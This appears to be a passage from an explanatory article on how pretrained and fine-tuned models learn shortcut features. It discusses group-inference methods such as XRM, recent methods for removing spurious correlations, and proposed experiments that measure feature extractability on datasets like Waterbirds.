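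Warning the models about misleading features helped, as naming the feature did for fine-tuned text classifiers. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent. Fine-tuning helped more. Yang, Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated pictures for some of the shortcuts, and its accuracy on questions with other shortcuts rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent. However, its overall performance fell by about 14 per cent, which suggests that the shortcuts had been useful on ordinary questions.

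Pretraining on varied data evidently doesn't remove shortcuts, but it makes them harder to address with group inference. The correlation behind a shortcut is somewhere in a huge pretraining dataset without labels for the task, so there are no training errors to upweight. Group inference can still be applied to the fine-tuning data, but the model may have already learned shortcuts in pretraining that those data neither contain nor contradict.

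Recent methods have started to address fine-tuning directly. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses how spurious correlations enter a model during fine-tuning, and removes them without removing the underlying factors. Its method outperformed earlier ones on real fine-tuning tasks. *Let Samples Speak* criticises methods that filter features by assuming a bias towards simplicity, and instead looks for examples that are unusually dispersed in the learned feature space. Neither method needs to assume that the simpler feature is learned first, although *Let Samples Speak* does assume a dominant shortcut.

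### Measuring the order before fine-tuning

Whether a shortcut is learned before the core feature depends on both the dataset and the pretrained model. A practitioner who has a particular shortcut in mind can measure how extractable it and the core feature are before fine-tuning, using a small sample in which the two are uncorrelated. If the core feature is more extractable, early errors are unlikely to identify minority-group examples, and upweighting the misclassified examples could do harm. This test doesn't help with shortcuts that nobody has thought of, which group inference was designed to handle.

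The measurement also has to match how the model will be trained. XRM, for instance, infers the groups by training linear classifiers (probes) on a frozen network. Since probes and fine-tuned models rank features differently, the shortcut that XRM finds may not be the one a fully fine-tuned model relies on.

A decisive test would use several pretrained models, untrained copies of the same architectures, and datasets annotated for both the core feature and the shortcut. For each combination of model and dataset, researchers would measure the minimum description length (MDL) of each feature. They would then train the model on the biased data and test it every few steps, because a pretrained network may pass through a shortcut phase in much less than an epoch. At each test they would record how well the model's predictions follow each feature on balanced data, and what share of its errors are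 on minority examples. If the ratio of the two MDLs, together with the correlation strength, predicts these results for datasets and models left out of the analysis, practitioners could use both measures to decide when to infer groups from early errors.

Even if features that are more accessible in a pretrained model are learned earlier, accessibility may not be the cause. To test this, researchers could briefly train one copy of the model on backgrounds and another on bird species, then fine-tune both on Waterbirds. If accessibility is the cause, the first copy should rely on backgrounds for a long period and make errors that help identify the groups, while the second should do so only briefly or not at all.
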